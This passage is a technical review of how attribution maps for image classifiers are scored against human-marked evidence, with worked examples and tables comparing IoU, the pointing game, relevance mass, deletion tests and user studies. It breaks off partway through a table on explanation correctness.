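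White and colleagues acknowledge that their scores have counterexamples. They also report IoU, which they note can be too high for a map that overlaps a large target but misses several small ones. They argue that the two scores together give a good indication of performance. In the new pointing game, their explanation method beat its competitors, including Grad-CAM and LIME, by an average of 27% on the X-rays. However, the game requires a hit on every target, so it penalises a map that shows only one of several sufficient regions, which is an odd fit for a paper about overdetermination.

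### Effects of the attribution method

A map can also merge or lose regions because of how the attribution method works. Grad-CAM's weight for each grid of activity, or channel, is the average gradient over the whole grid. Klotz and colleagues show what happens when one channel responds to two objects of equal size. If the gradient is u at one object and v at the other, and each object covers N of the grid's Z positions, then

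weight = (N/Z) × (u + v).

The same weight applies to both objects, so the map can't show which mattered more. The table covers the case where activity is equal at both objects, and it leaves out the constant N/Z.

| Gradient at object A | Gradient at object B | Map at A | Map at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | −3 | 0 | 0 |

In the middle row, object B counts against the answer but appears as support for it. In the last row, the weight is negative and Grad-CAM drops the negative result, so object A disappears from the map although it supports the answer. The problem is less severe in real networks because they have many channels, and some may respond to only one of the objects. Multiplying the gradient and the activation at each position before adding the channels would keep the objects' contributions separate.

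In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, the CheXlocalize comparison with radiologists, Saporta, Gui and colleagues report that when a finding appeared in several places on an X-ray, Grad-CAM often merged them into one large highlighted area. Yet the number of places had no significant effect on Grad-CAM's IoU or its hit rate in the pointing game. The gap between its hit rate and that of the radiologists grew with the number of places, so the radiologists must have done better when there were more places to hit. Grad-CAM didn't benefit in the same way, perhaps because the peak of a merged area can lie between two lesions.

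Layer-wise relevance propagation distributes a fixed total of attribution, so it can lose the larger region instead. If both people in the example scene contribute equally to the answer, each receives half of the attribution, and each of the far person's 4 cells is four times as bright as each of the near person's 16. A cut-off at half the maximum then removes the near person. The pooled Dice is 0.333 for this map and 0.889 for the one-region map, although each map shows one of the two people. The average Dice per person is 0.5 for both maps.

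Soft scoring avoids the cut-off, but larger regions still count for more. If every marked cell has the same weight, the near person accounts for 80% of the human evidence. A map that divides its attribution equally between the two people then has a shared mass of 0.70, compared with 0.80 for the one-region map. If the reference gives each person half the weight, the equal map scores 1 and the one-region map scores 0.50.

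## How the kind of mark, the threshold and the metric change the ranking

Most studies that compare attribution methods use one kind of mark, one threshold and one metric, and report a single ranking. Karagoz and colleagues varied all three on the same images to see how much the results depend on them. They described the shapes of the maps from 15 attribution methods, then scored four of the methods on four datasets.

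### Two descriptors of a map's shape

Both descriptors use only the 10% of pixels with the largest absolute attribution, and neither uses the marks. Boundary mass ratio is the share of this attribution that lies on the edge of the retained area:

boundary mass ratio = (attribution on edge pixels) / (attribution on all retained pixels).

If the roughly 5,000 pixels retained from a 224 by 224 image have equal values and form one square, the ratio is about 0.06. If they are isolated dots or form a thin outline, every pixel is on an edge and the ratio is 1, so it doesn't distinguish dots from outlines.

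Local entropy is meant to separate them. It divides the map into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and measures how evenly the attribution in each patch is divided among the retained pixels. If q(i) is pixel i's share of the patch's retained attribution, and n is the number of retained pixels in the patch, then

patch entropy = −[sum over i of q(i) × ln q(i)] / ln n.

A patch with two retained pixels of equal value has an entropy of 1, and a patch with two retained pixels of values 3 and 1 has an entropy of 0.81. Patches with fewer than two retained pixels count as 0, and local entropy is the average over all patches. Karagoz and colleagues interpret a high value as scattered, noisy attribution. But the formula does not use the pixels' positions within a patch, so 25 equal pixels have the same entropy whether they form a tight block or are isolated from each other. Scattered maps score high mainly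 because they leave few patches empty.

The ratio and the entropy together give four types of map: "region" (both low), "boundary" (high ratio, low entropy), "spread" (low ratio, high entropy) and "scatter" (both high). Integrated Gradients was classed as boundary on one dataset and scatter on another.

### The winner under each configuration

For the scoring experiment, Karagoz and colleagues used Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, the plain gradient, and Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Grad-CAM with Guided Backpropagation. The datasets were 140 artificial images of circles, squares and triangles, 210 three-dimensional versions with spheres, cubes and pyramids, 1,000 brain scans, and 50 CT scans of lungs. For hard scoring, they kept the top 10% of each map.

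The study used IoU, the pointing game, relevance mass, Hausdorff distance and a "background energy ratio", each in a soft and a hard form. Because the metrics have different scales, the study converted every score to a z-score, the number of standard deviations a method is above or below the average of the four methods. It then averaged the z-scores over all the metrics except the background energy ratio. The table shows the method with the highest average for each kind of mark.

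| Dataset | Scoring | Region | Boundary | Box | Point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D shapes | Soft | Integrated Gradients | Guided Grad-CAM | Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients |
| 2D shapes | Hard | Integrated Gradients | Guided Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM | Integrated Gradients |
| 3D shapes | Soft | Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients | Grad-CAM |
| 3D shapes | Hard | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM |
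| Brain scans | Soft | Guided Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM |
| Brain scans | Hard | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM |
| Lung scans | Soft | Plain gradient | Plain gradient | Plain gradient | Plain gradient |
| Lung scans | Hard | Plain gradient | Plain gradient | Plain gradient | Grad-CAM |

Switching from soft to hard scoring changes which method ranks first in 9 of the 16 combinations of dataset and mark, including every combination with the brain scans. The ranking also depends on the dataset. The plain gradient ranks first in most comparisons on the lung scans but last in every comparison on the 2D shapes.

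The kind of mark can change the ranking because maps differ in shape. Suppose an object fills a square of 10 by 10 cells. One map highlights the whole square, and another highlights only its outermost ring of 36 cells. Against the filled square, the first map has an IoU of 1 and the second has 0.36. If people mark only the ring, the scores swap.

The z-scores don't show how large the differences between methods are. If one method scores 0.41 and the other three score 0.40, its z-score is 1.5, the highest possible with four methods, and it would still be 1.5 if the method scored 0.90. On the 2D shapes, Integrated Gradients has a z-score of 1.29 for hard IoU against the point mark. But that mark is a disc of about 13 pixels and each map keeps about 5,000, so no method's IoU could exceed roughly 0.003. Another weakness is that a quarter of each soft average comes from the soft directed distance,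 which favours maps concentrated on a single pixel.

### Agreement between soft and hard scoring

Karagoz and colleagues summarise the effect of soft and hard scoring with Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between two rankings:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / (all pairs).

Tau runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. For each attribution method, they ranked the four kinds of mark by z-score, once under soft scoring and once under hard scoring. They then computed tau between the two rankings and averaged it over the four methods.

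| Dataset | Average tau | Methods whose best mark changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2D shapes | 0.67 | 25% |
| Brain scans | 0.42 | 25% |
| 3D shapes | 0.42 | 50% |
| Lung scans | −0.17 | 75% |

On the lung scans, soft scoring ranks the marks for Guided Grad-CAM in the order box, region, boundary, point, and hard scoring reverses that order.

Tau here compares the order of the marks for each method, not the order of the methods, so it does not show how often the winning method changes. The winner changes for every mark on the brain scans, where tau is a moderate 0.42, but for only one mark on the lung scans, where tau is lowest.

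A method's "best" mark is the one on which it does best relative to the other three methods, and the method may not match that mark well. On the 2D shapes, the plain gradient's best mark is the point, even though it still comes last there.

With four methods, 25% is one method. On the brain scans, that method was Grad-CAM, whose best mark changed from the box to the region. Under hard scoring, its average z-score was 1.206 for the box and 1.212 for the region, so the change hardly matters. Karagoz and colleagues resampled the images 1,000 times and found the results under soft scoring mostly stable, but less so for the 50 lung scans. For those scans, the 95% interval for Grad-CAM's average z-score against boxes ran from −0.88 to −0.13.

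### Sensitivity to the threshold

Karagoz and colleagues tested the hard metrics at ten cut-offs, from the top 1% of pixels to all of them. They measured each metric's sensitivity to the cut-off by the interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of its scores across cut-offs. The pointing game was the least sensitive and the Hausdorff distance the most, with IoU and relevance mass in between.

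The pointing game is the least sensitive metric and the Hausdorff distance the most sensitive, partly for technical reasons. Every cut-off keeps the highest pixel, so the pointing game's result can't change. The Hausdorff distance seems to be in pixels, while the other scores run from 0 to 1. If so, a distance that varies by two pixels counts as more sensitive than an IoU that varies over its whole range. Dividing the distances by the image's diagonal would be fairer, although the Hausdorff distance might still be the most sensitive because of stray pixels.

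The appendix also reports the range of cut-offs over which each score is "stable", meaning close to its value at a cut-off of 100%. But at 100% a map highlights every pixel, or at least every pixel with some attribution. A stable score may just be the score of a map that covers nearly everything, so stability doesn't show that the result at the usual 10% is reliable.

Aksoy measured how the cut-off, a fraction of the scaled map's maximum, affects the ranking of seven methods on 500 images of skin lesions. The table gives the average IoU for five of the methods. XRAI, the first, adds up Integrated Gradients values over whole segments of the image.

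| Method | Cut-off 0.3 | Cut-off 0.5 | Cut-off 0.7 | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.278 | 0.233 | 0.148 | 0.184 |
| LIME | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.141 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.198 | 0.110 | 0.054 | 0.117 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.186 | 0.127 | 0.067 | 0.115 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.090 | 0.042 | 0.020 | 0.061 |

As the threshold rises, LIME moves from fourth place to first. Its score stays the same because its maps are in effect yes-or-no regions, while the other methods lose overlap.

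Aksoy proposes the area under the curve of IoU against cut-off, from 0.05 to 0.95, as a threshold-free score. The score still depends on how the map is scaled, because squaring every value would keep the order of the pixels but change the area. Because the range is 0.9 wide, the area can't exceed 0.9, and LIME's area is 10% below its constant IoU.

According to the paper, the cut-off can alter rankings by more than 200 percentage points. That figure compares the area with the IoU at single cut-offs for plain Integrated Gradients, which ranks last at all three cut-offs. The change in LIME's rank is better evidence that the cut-off matters.

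The choice of test images can have a similar effect. In Aksoy's data, a version of Integrated Gradients that starts from a blurred image ranks second of seven on small lesions and sixth on large ones. *MedicalPatchNet* (Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues, 2026) reports another example with chest X-rays. Its classifier scores each patch of an X-ray separately, so the patch scores serve as the attribution map. On findings that were present and highlighted, Grad-CAM++ had a mean IoU of 0.238 and the patch scores 0.168. When the average also included missed findings and false highlights, both of which have an IoU of 0, the patch scores had the higher mean, at 0.069 compared with 0.054 for Grad-CAM++.

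Nishankar and colleagues blame inconsistent settings for many of the conflicting results in the literature, and use one fixed set of settings for every method. This makes the methods within one study comparable, but it doesn't show that the ranking would stay the same under different settings.

### Choosing a metric by the map or by the question

Karagoz and colleagues recommend choosing the metric to suit the shape of the attribution map. They suggest overlap metrics and region marks for compact maps, and the pointing game or relevance mass for maps that follow edges or are diffuse. They reason that each metric measures a different property, and that thresholding a diffuse map can discard faint but meaningful attribution, which makes its overlap score depend heavily on the threshold. They also advise researchers to use several metrics, in both soft and hard forms, and to report how stable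 the results are across thresholds.

Matching marks and metrics to each method can favour the method being tested. The procedure behind the recommended pairings picked, for each method, the marks and metrics that gave it the highest z-scores, so a "compatible" metric is one on which the method beat the other methods by the most, or lost by the least. On the 2D shapes with hard scoring, Grad-CAM scores highest against boxes, Guided Grad-CAM against boundaries and Integrated Gradients against regions. If each method were scored against its preferred mark, three of the four could rank first on the same images.

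The same problem occurs in the example scene. If someone chooses the metric to suit each map, scoring the compact one-region map by relevance mass and the broad, blurred map by coverage, both maps get a perfect 1.

Choosing the metric to fit the question avoids this, because the choice comes before the maps and applies to all of them. If a radiologist needs to know where to look first, the pointing game suits every method. If a surgeon needs the extent of a tumour, an overlap score against its outline is suitable, and a method that produces scattered dots should do badly. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026) reviews eleven surveys and lists five recurring problems, including a related one, the failure to declare which property a metric targets.

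The shape of a map is still worth reporting because it can explain a low score or show that a metric is unsuitable, as the Hausdorff distance is for scattered dots. Researchers should drop an unsuitable metric for all the methods in the comparison.

### Redundant metrics

Some metrics add no information because they can be calculated from another metric. The background energy ratio is the share of attribution outside the marked region, which equals 1 minus relevance mass. Karagoz and colleagues leave it out of their rankings because including it would count relevance mass twice.

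Their hard rankings contain another near-duplicate. If every map keeps K pixels, and TP of them are marked, then

precision = TP / K,

IoU = TP / (K + |G| − TP).

On any one image, both metrics rise with the number of true positives, and nothing else in them differs between methods, so they always rank the methods identically. Precision is the hard form of relevance mass, so two of the four metrics in the hard average measure almost the same thing. For Guided Grad-CAM against boundaries on the 2D shapes, both metrics have a z-score of 1.37.

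*Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (Fresz, Loercher and Huber, 2024) uses seven metrics. Among them, sensitivity and the false-negative rate are complementary, as are specificity and the false-positive rate. Each test image is a mosaic of four photographs, and the two that show the target class serve as the marked region. Positive attribution on these two photographs counts as true positive, and negative attribution on the others counts as true negative.

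Fresz and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how consistently each metric ranked the methods across mosaics. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for random rankings. For precision, which here equals relevance mass, alpha reached 0.88 on mosaics of cats and sports cars and 0.71 on mosaics from all of ImageNet. But different metrics usually ranked the methods differently. For example, B-cos, a type of network with built-in explanations, had high precision but a specificity near zero, because it produced hardly any negative attribution.

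When no formula connects two metrics, researchers can check whether they are redundant by correlating their scores. In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues compared 14 metrics on nine attribution methods and three trivial maps. They called two metrics potentially redundant if Kendall's tau exceeded 0.9. Sparseness and entropy exceeded this threshold in all three tests, with values of 0.94 to 1.00. The average and maximum change in a map after slight noise exceeded it in two tests (0.91 and 1.00) but not in the third (0.88). Metrics from different families had no significant correlation. None of the 14 was an agreement score, so these results don't show which agreement scores are redundant in practice.

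A low correlation with other metrics doesn't prove that a metric is useful, because a noisy metric also correlates weakly with the others. In *DocXEval* (2026), which tests explanations of models that read documents, two faithfulness metrics were unrelated to all the others, and neither reliably distinguished between explanation methods. Correlations also depend on which methods a study includes, whereas a formula relating two metrics holds for any attribution map.

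Metrics also conflicted in a larger benchmark cited in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026). The benchmark covered 17 attribution methods and 20 metrics in 7,560 combinations, and the conflicts made the rankings unreliable.

### Disagreement between annotators

Agreement scores also depend on who made the marks. In *What is a salient object?* (2014), 70 people outlined the most striking object in photographs, and their outlines had an average overlap of only 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. Overlap was lowest in scenes with several foreground objects. Agreement is much higher when the target is unambiguous. In *REFLACX, a dataset of reports and eye-tracking data*, radiologists' boxes around the heart and lungs had an average IoU of about 0.92. In *MedSPOT* (2026), annotators' boxes around buttons and other screen elements had an average IoU of 0.874. An IoU of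 0.6 would therefore be poor for screen elements but above the average agreement between people for striking objects.

People also disagree more about some parts of an object than others. Five experts who drew boxes on tomato plants for *Tomato Multi-Angle Multi-Pose Dataset for Fine-Grained Phenotyping* (2025) agreed on the main parts and differed at the edges. If this is typical, boundary marks consist mostly of pixels on which people disagree, and the ceiling on scores is lower for them than for filled regions.

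As with gaze, a map can score higher than the average agreement between pairs of annotators. Suppose three experts each mark ten cells, eight that all three mark and two that neither of the others marks. Any two experts have a Dice score of 0.80. A map that highlights only the eight common cells has a Dice score of 0.89 with every expert. It scores higher because it leaves out the cells that only one expert marked, not because it is better than the experts at finding evidence.

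An automatic judge can agree with a consensus more than people agree with each other. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people and an automatic judge rated 168 images. The people had an average pairwise kappa of 0.53, while the judge had a kappa of 0.73 with their majority verdict, higher than any pair of people. They were rating images rather than marking evidence, but the same arithmetic applies. For a map scored against a consensus, one expert's score against the consensus of the others is a fairer ceiling than pairwise agreement.

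The human benchmark can also be low for a particular finding. In the chest X-ray study, the radiologist's point fell inside the reference outline for 97% of enlarged hearts but only 51% of consolidations. Two of the five attribution methods scored higher on consolidation, at 54% and 52%. Their confidence intervals spanned roughly 36–71%, so these scores are not evidence that either method locates consolidation better than a radiologist.

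*An Empirical Study into Annotator Agreement, Ground Truth Estimation, and Algorithm Evaluation* (2013) explains that disagreement between annotators sets a minimum for their errors. If three of five people mark a pixel, at least two must be wrong about it, whatever the right answer is. Merging their marks gives a single reference but doesn't remove this uncertainty. For example, *Alternative Strategies to Generate Class Activation Maps Supporting AI-based Advice* merges four clinicians' marks of spinal fractures before computing IoU, so the score doesn't show how much the clinicians disagreed.

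People also disagree when they compare the maps directly. For *Learning a Saliency Evaluation Metric Using Crowdsourced Perceptual Judgments* (2018), 16 people judged which of two maps was better. In about a fifth of the 8,400 comparisons, fewer than ten chose the same map.

Random disagreement between annotators tends to average out over many images, but consistent differences in how tightly they outline evidence can change the ranking. Suppose one map highlights a block of 4 by 4 cells, and another highlights a block of 6 by 6 around the same centre. An expert who outlines tightly marks the smaller block, which gives the maps Dice scores of 1 and 0.62. An expert who outlines generously marks the larger block, which reverses the scores. Researchers with several annotators should therefore score the methods against each person separately and report whether the ranking changes.

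## Agreement scores beside deletion tests and human performance

Agreement scores alone can't establish faithfulness, because they use only the map and the evidence people marked. Maps with higher agreement could still be more faithful in practice, or more helpful to the people who use them. To find out, researchers have also evaluated the same maps by altering the image and recording the model's response, or by running experiments with users.

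### How deletion and insertion tests work

Deletion tests cover the parts of an image step by step, starting with those the map ranks highest, and insertion tests restore them in the same order. *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods* (Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère, 2022) explains that the model runs again after each step, and that the score is the area under the curve of its output for the class it originally predicted. A small area is good for deletion, because the output falls quickly if the map gives the highest ranks to the pixels that most affect it, while a large area is good for insertion.

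Suppose an image has four equal parts, and the model's output is the sum of their contributions: 0.6 from part A, 0.3 from part B, and nothing from parts C and D. Covering a part removes its contribution. People marked only part B as evidence.

| Map | Values for A, B, C, D | Relevance mass | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the model | 6, 3, 0, 0 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| Follows the marks | 1, 8, 0, 0 | 0.89 | 0.26 | 0.64 |

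The second map has higher relevance mass, but the first does better on both of the other tests. The output drops from 0.9 to 0.3 and then to 0 with the first map, and from 0.9 to 0.6 and then to 0 with the second.

Both tests use only the order of the cells, so a map with the values 100, 1, 0 and 0 would get the same results as the first map. Gomez and colleagues therefore also correlated the attribution values with the size of each change in output. For six kinds of map on a network that recognises bird species, the correlation was 0.31–0.57 for covering parts of the image but slightly negative for restoring them. The maps' values therefore barely reflected how much each part contributed to the insertion curve.

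### Brain scans before and after a change in training

*Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* compares two versions of a classifier that distinguishes three types of brain tumour. The data are 3,064 scan slices from 233 patients, with tumours outlined by radiologists. One version had ordinary training. The other was also trained to keep its Grad-CAM maps consistent, so that if a scan is flipped or cropped, its map should change in the same way. Neither version used the tumour outlines in training.

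The researchers divided the patients into five groups and, for each group, tested a network that had not been trained on those patients. The table shows the average and standard deviation across the five groups. Region removal is a deletion test that divides the scan into 70 segments and removes them in order of average attribution.

| Measure | Ordinary training | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|
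| Pointing game | 27.24% ± 3.76 | 36.02% ± 4.00 |
| Relevance mass | 11.17% ± 1.60 | 18.01% ± 2.70 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 ± 0.06 | 0.78 ± 0.07 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 ± 0.07 | 0.41 ± 0.07 |
| Region removal (higher is better) | 0.57 ± 0.04 | 0.57 ± 0.07 |

Both agreement scores rose for every tumour type, while results improved on the insertion test, worsened on the deletion test and stayed the same on the region removal test. The researchers conclude that better agreement with the outlines is not evidence that faithfulness improved in general.

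The changes in insertion and deletion scores are smaller than the standard deviations, so the results don't show whether faithfulness rose slightly, fell slightly or stayed the same.

Another, simpler explanation for the opposite results is that the new training changed the classifier as well as its maps. Both areas rose by 0.05, which would happen if the new classifier's output on partly hidden scans were 0.05 higher at every step, even if the maps were no better or worse. For one tumour type, meningioma, both areas fell, from 0.96 to 0.90 for insertion and from 0.69 to 0.41 for deletion. Insertion and deletion are therefore easier to interpret when they compare several maps of one model than when they compare two models.

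The study used one dataset, one type of network, one attribution method and one random seed. It didn't measure the consistency that the new training was meant to produce. Even after that training, 82% of the attribution lay outside the tumours, although the classifier had an accuracy of about 95%. Since other parts of these scans also indicate the tumour type, some of that attribution may be correct.

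### Trivial maps as a control

A trivial map is one that researchers make without using the model, such as a map of the image's edges. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared the output of attribution methods with edge maps. If an edge map gets a high agreement score on some set of images, a high score on those images doesn't require any information about the model.

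Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, tested attribution maps from a detector they had built to distinguish AI-generated product photographs from real ones. They used 200 photographs in which an AI tool had edited one area. The marked region was the area the tool had been told to change, so the marks involved no human judgement about evidence. The controls were three trivial maps: random noise, a blob at the centre, and the image's edges.

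They measured faithfulness by blurring the highlighted patches in order and averaging the drop in the detector's score. For each photograph, they then subtracted the drop that a random map produced. This paired comparison removes differences between photographs. For example, if an attribution map produces drops of 0.50 and 0.10 on two photographs, and a random map produces drops of 0.45 and 0.05, the attribution map's advantage is 0.05 on both.

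To see how much the average advantage depends on the choice of photographs, Kuturin and colleagues resampled the photographs 2,000 times, with repeats allowed, and took the interval containing the middle 95% of the averages. A map passes the control only if the whole interval is above zero. The table shows some of the results.

| Map | Deletion advantage over random | Pixel average precision | Relevance mass | Pointing game |
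|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | – | 0.170 | 0.168 | 0.075 |
| Central blob | 0.037 (−0.055 to 0.098) | 0.462 | 0.216 | 0.560 |
| Edge map | 0.015 (−0.009 to 0.040) | 0.380 | 0.252 | 0.650 |
| Occlusion | 0.176 (0.139 to 0.220) | 0.256 | 0.287 | 0.605 |
| Region ensemble | 0.155 (0.124 to 0.193) | 0.466 | 0.226 | 0.440 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.119 (0.088 to 0.158) | 0.180 | 0.207 | 0.170 |
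| Pool decomposition | 0.045 (0.019 to 0.073) | 0.138 | 0.179 | 0.240 |

The researchers developed the region ensemble and pool decomposition themselves. The region ensemble combines three maps computed over small groups of similar pixels. Pool decomposition measures how much each patch contributes to the image summary that the detector uses for its decision.

The edge map had the best score in the pointing game. RISE scored 0.800, but only 5 of its 200 maps had any positive attribution. The central blob almost tied with the region ensemble on pixel average precision, but neither of these trivial maps passed the deletion control. The blob does better on large edits because they nearly always cover the centre. It scored 0.290 on the 58 photographs with small edits, against 0.336 for the ensemble, and 0.925 on the 8 with the largest edits, against 0.743.

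Pool decomposition, by contrast, passed the deletion control but had lower pixel average precision than random noise. It beat random noise in the pointing game and slightly on relevance mass, so whether it agrees with the marks better or worse than chance depends on the statistic.

Kuturin and colleagues conclude that the faithfulness ranking follows none of the agreement rankings, but their figures show a moderate relationship between faithfulness and agreement. The next table gives the Spearman correlation between each agreement score and the deletion advantage, first for the 14 attribution methods that produced usable maps for nearly all the photographs, then with the blob and the edge map included.

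| Agreement score | Attribution methods only | With the two trivial maps |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance mass | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Pointing game | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| Pixel average precision | 0.65 | 0.39 |

Among real attribution methods, agreement carried some information about faithfulness to this detector. The correlations are rough because several of the methods are closely related. Agreement is still not a safe way to choose a map, since choosing by pointing-game score would have selected the edge map.

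The marks are a weak point of the study. With one of the three editing tools, a median of 34.5% of the changed area lay outside the region the tool was supposed to change. The detector also missed 125 of the 200 edits, and a faithful map need not highlight an edit that the detector didn't respond to.

The deletion results also depend on the detector. An earlier version classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real, and none of its attribution maps did better than random noise. With the later version, 12 of the 15 attribution methods passed on edited photographs and 8 passed on a separate set of 60 fully generated images. On the generated images, the central blob did worse than random noise.

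### When tests of faithfulness conflict

A defender of agreement scores could reply that deletion tests are unreliable themselves, and there is good evidence for this. When Kuturin and colleagues replaced pixels with the average colour instead of blurring them, one family of maps went from an advantage to a disadvantage on the earlier detector.

This can happen even with a simple model. Suppose the output is 3 times the first input plus the second input, and the inputs are 1 and 5. Setting the first input to zero lowers the output by 3, and setting the second to zero lowers it by 5, so the second should rank higher. If each input is instead lowered by 1, the output falls by 3 for the first and by 1 for the second, so the first should rank higher. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove more generally that, for linear models, replacing inputs with zero favours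 Integrated Gradients, Occlusion and RISE, while adding random noise favours the plain gradient and SmoothGrad.

Picard and colleagues also tested more than 15 attribution methods on an ordinary image classifier and found that the methods' ranking on the deletion test changed with what replaced the deleted pixels. The insertion ranking was more stable, but this was because about 80% of the insertion score came from images very unlike the training data. The test therefore largely measured how soon each map made the image look normal again.

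A poor replacement for deleted patches can also hide real differences. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, compared deletion scores for a transformer that classifies breast scans. They deleted patches either by painting them black, with a value outside the range of any real scan, or by attention masking, which leaves them out of the network's calculations.

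| Map | Black patches | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.417 |

All three methods look about as good as random noise with black patches, but clearly better than it with attention masking. Poolpol and colleagues emphasise the change in ranking between the best two methods, but those differences are well within the margins of error. The change in the gap between the methods and random noise is more convincing evidence that the replacement matters. Their classifier was right only 57% of the time, and attention masking works only for transformers.

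Better replacements will not remove every conflict, because the tests also measure different things. Suppose a classifier recognises a bird from its beak, wing and tail, with these outputs:

| Visible parts | Output |
|---|---|
| All three | 0.95 |
| All but the beak | 0.50 |
| All but the wing | 0.90 |
| Beak only | 0.10 |
| Wing only | 0.40 |

Removing the beak lowers the model's output much more than removing the wing, but the wing alone preserves more of the output than the beak alone. A map that highlights the beak therefore scores better on comprehensiveness, which measures how much the output drops when the highlighted part is removed. A map that highlights the wing scores better on sufficiency, which measures how much of the output remains when only the highlighted part is visible.

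Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that these two criteria can rank explanations in opposite orders. They prove that each can also conflict in this way with infidelity, which measures how well the attribution values predict changes in the output. They then describe eight criteria in a common form with three choices: which altered inputs to compare, which model responses count in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results.

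In their view, most of the disagreement comes from ambiguity rather than measurement error. A highlighted region can mean that the prediction depends on it or that the region is enough for the prediction. Requiring faithfulness in general doesn't settle which meaning applies, so the choice has to depend on how the map will be used. A developer who suspects that a hospital's label in the corner of a scan affects the output needs a deletion test. An insertion test is more useful to a radiologist who will examine only the highlighted area. Insertion and deletion scores in the brain tumour study could therefore move in different directions without either being wrong.

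This analysis doesn't support agreement scores, because its common form covers only criteria that depend on the model's output. Conflicts between deletion tests are a reason to report several of them and to state what replaces the deleted input in each. *SVD-Fusion CAM* follows this approach when it treats agreement and deletion scores as complementary but imperfect.

### Whether better scores help people

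Even a faithful map may be of little use to the person looking at it. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, from 2021, was an early test of whether agreement scores predict usefulness. In the study, 320 people saw photographs with a classifier's predicted label and confidence, and judged whether the label was correct. Some also saw a heat map or three similar training images. One type of heat map came from a separate network that finds the most striking object in a photograph, so it contained no information about the classifier. The table shows participants' average accuracy on a mixture of ordinary photographs and photographs altered to fool the classifier.

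| Additional information | Everyday objects | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Striking-object map | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Extremal Perturbation searches for a small set of pixels that keeps the classifier's confidence high. Neither attribution method was significantly better than the striking-object map on either set of photographs.

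The researchers then correlated people's accuracy on each photograph with three agreement scores. For Grad-CAM on everyday objects, the correlation was 0.22 for IoU and 0.21 for the pointing game, which would explain about 5% of the variation in accuracy. For the other combinations of method and photographs, the correlations ranged from −0.12 to 0.07. People often answered correctly even when the map missed the object, presumably because they could recognise it themselves.

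These correlations come only from photographs that the classifier labelled correctly, so they show whether a well-placed map helps people accept a correct label, but not whether it helps them notice a wrong one. Only a few people saw each combination of photograph and map, so the accuracy measured for each combination was noisy, which would weaken any correlation.

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022) tested a different kind of usefulness, whether maps teach people to predict the model. The 1,150 participants studied photographs with the model's predictions, and most also saw a heat map. They then predicted the model's answers for new photographs without any map. Utility is the accuracy of participants who had seen maps divided by the accuracy of those who had not, combined over three rounds.

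| Map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control without the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |

Colin and colleagues had trained the husky and wolf classifier on biased photographs, so it relied on snow or grass in the background. Maps helped people most with this classifier. After the last round, people who had studied Grad-CAM maps predicted 84% of its answers, compared with 63% for those without maps. Colin and colleagues didn't compute agreement scores, but a map that highlighted the snow would have scored badly against an outline of the animal.

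Deletion scores didn't predict utility either. Some of the least useful methods had the best deletion scores, although six methods on two successful tasks are too few to establish a negative relationship. Fel later found that insertion and a third faithfulness measure predicted utility no better.

None of the maps helped people on the task with two fox species. Colin and colleagues suggest that a map shows which part of an image the model uses, but not which features of that part matter. Knowing that a classifier uses the ears doesn't help much if the two species have similar ears. Across the tasks, maps were less useful when the highlighted parts of the two classes looked more alike.

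*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024), a later review of 68 user studies of heat maps for images, supports the general result. It found that the heat maps often made no difference to people's performance or even lowered it. According to Müller, the results of user studies typically don't match automatic scores, whether those scores measure faithfulness or similarity to the areas that people select.

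Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, point out a weakness in the earlier comparisons. Different attribution methods produce maps that differ in sharpness and complexity as well as accuracy, and people can often solve image tasks without a map. Baer and colleagues instead used artificial curves, each with a peak or dip that determined a simulated AI's answer. The curves had other peaks and dips of similar size, so people needed the heat map to find the right one. The researchers moved the highlighted area so that 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the true feature, without changing its appearance.

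| Overlap with the true feature | Correct predictions of the AI's answer |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
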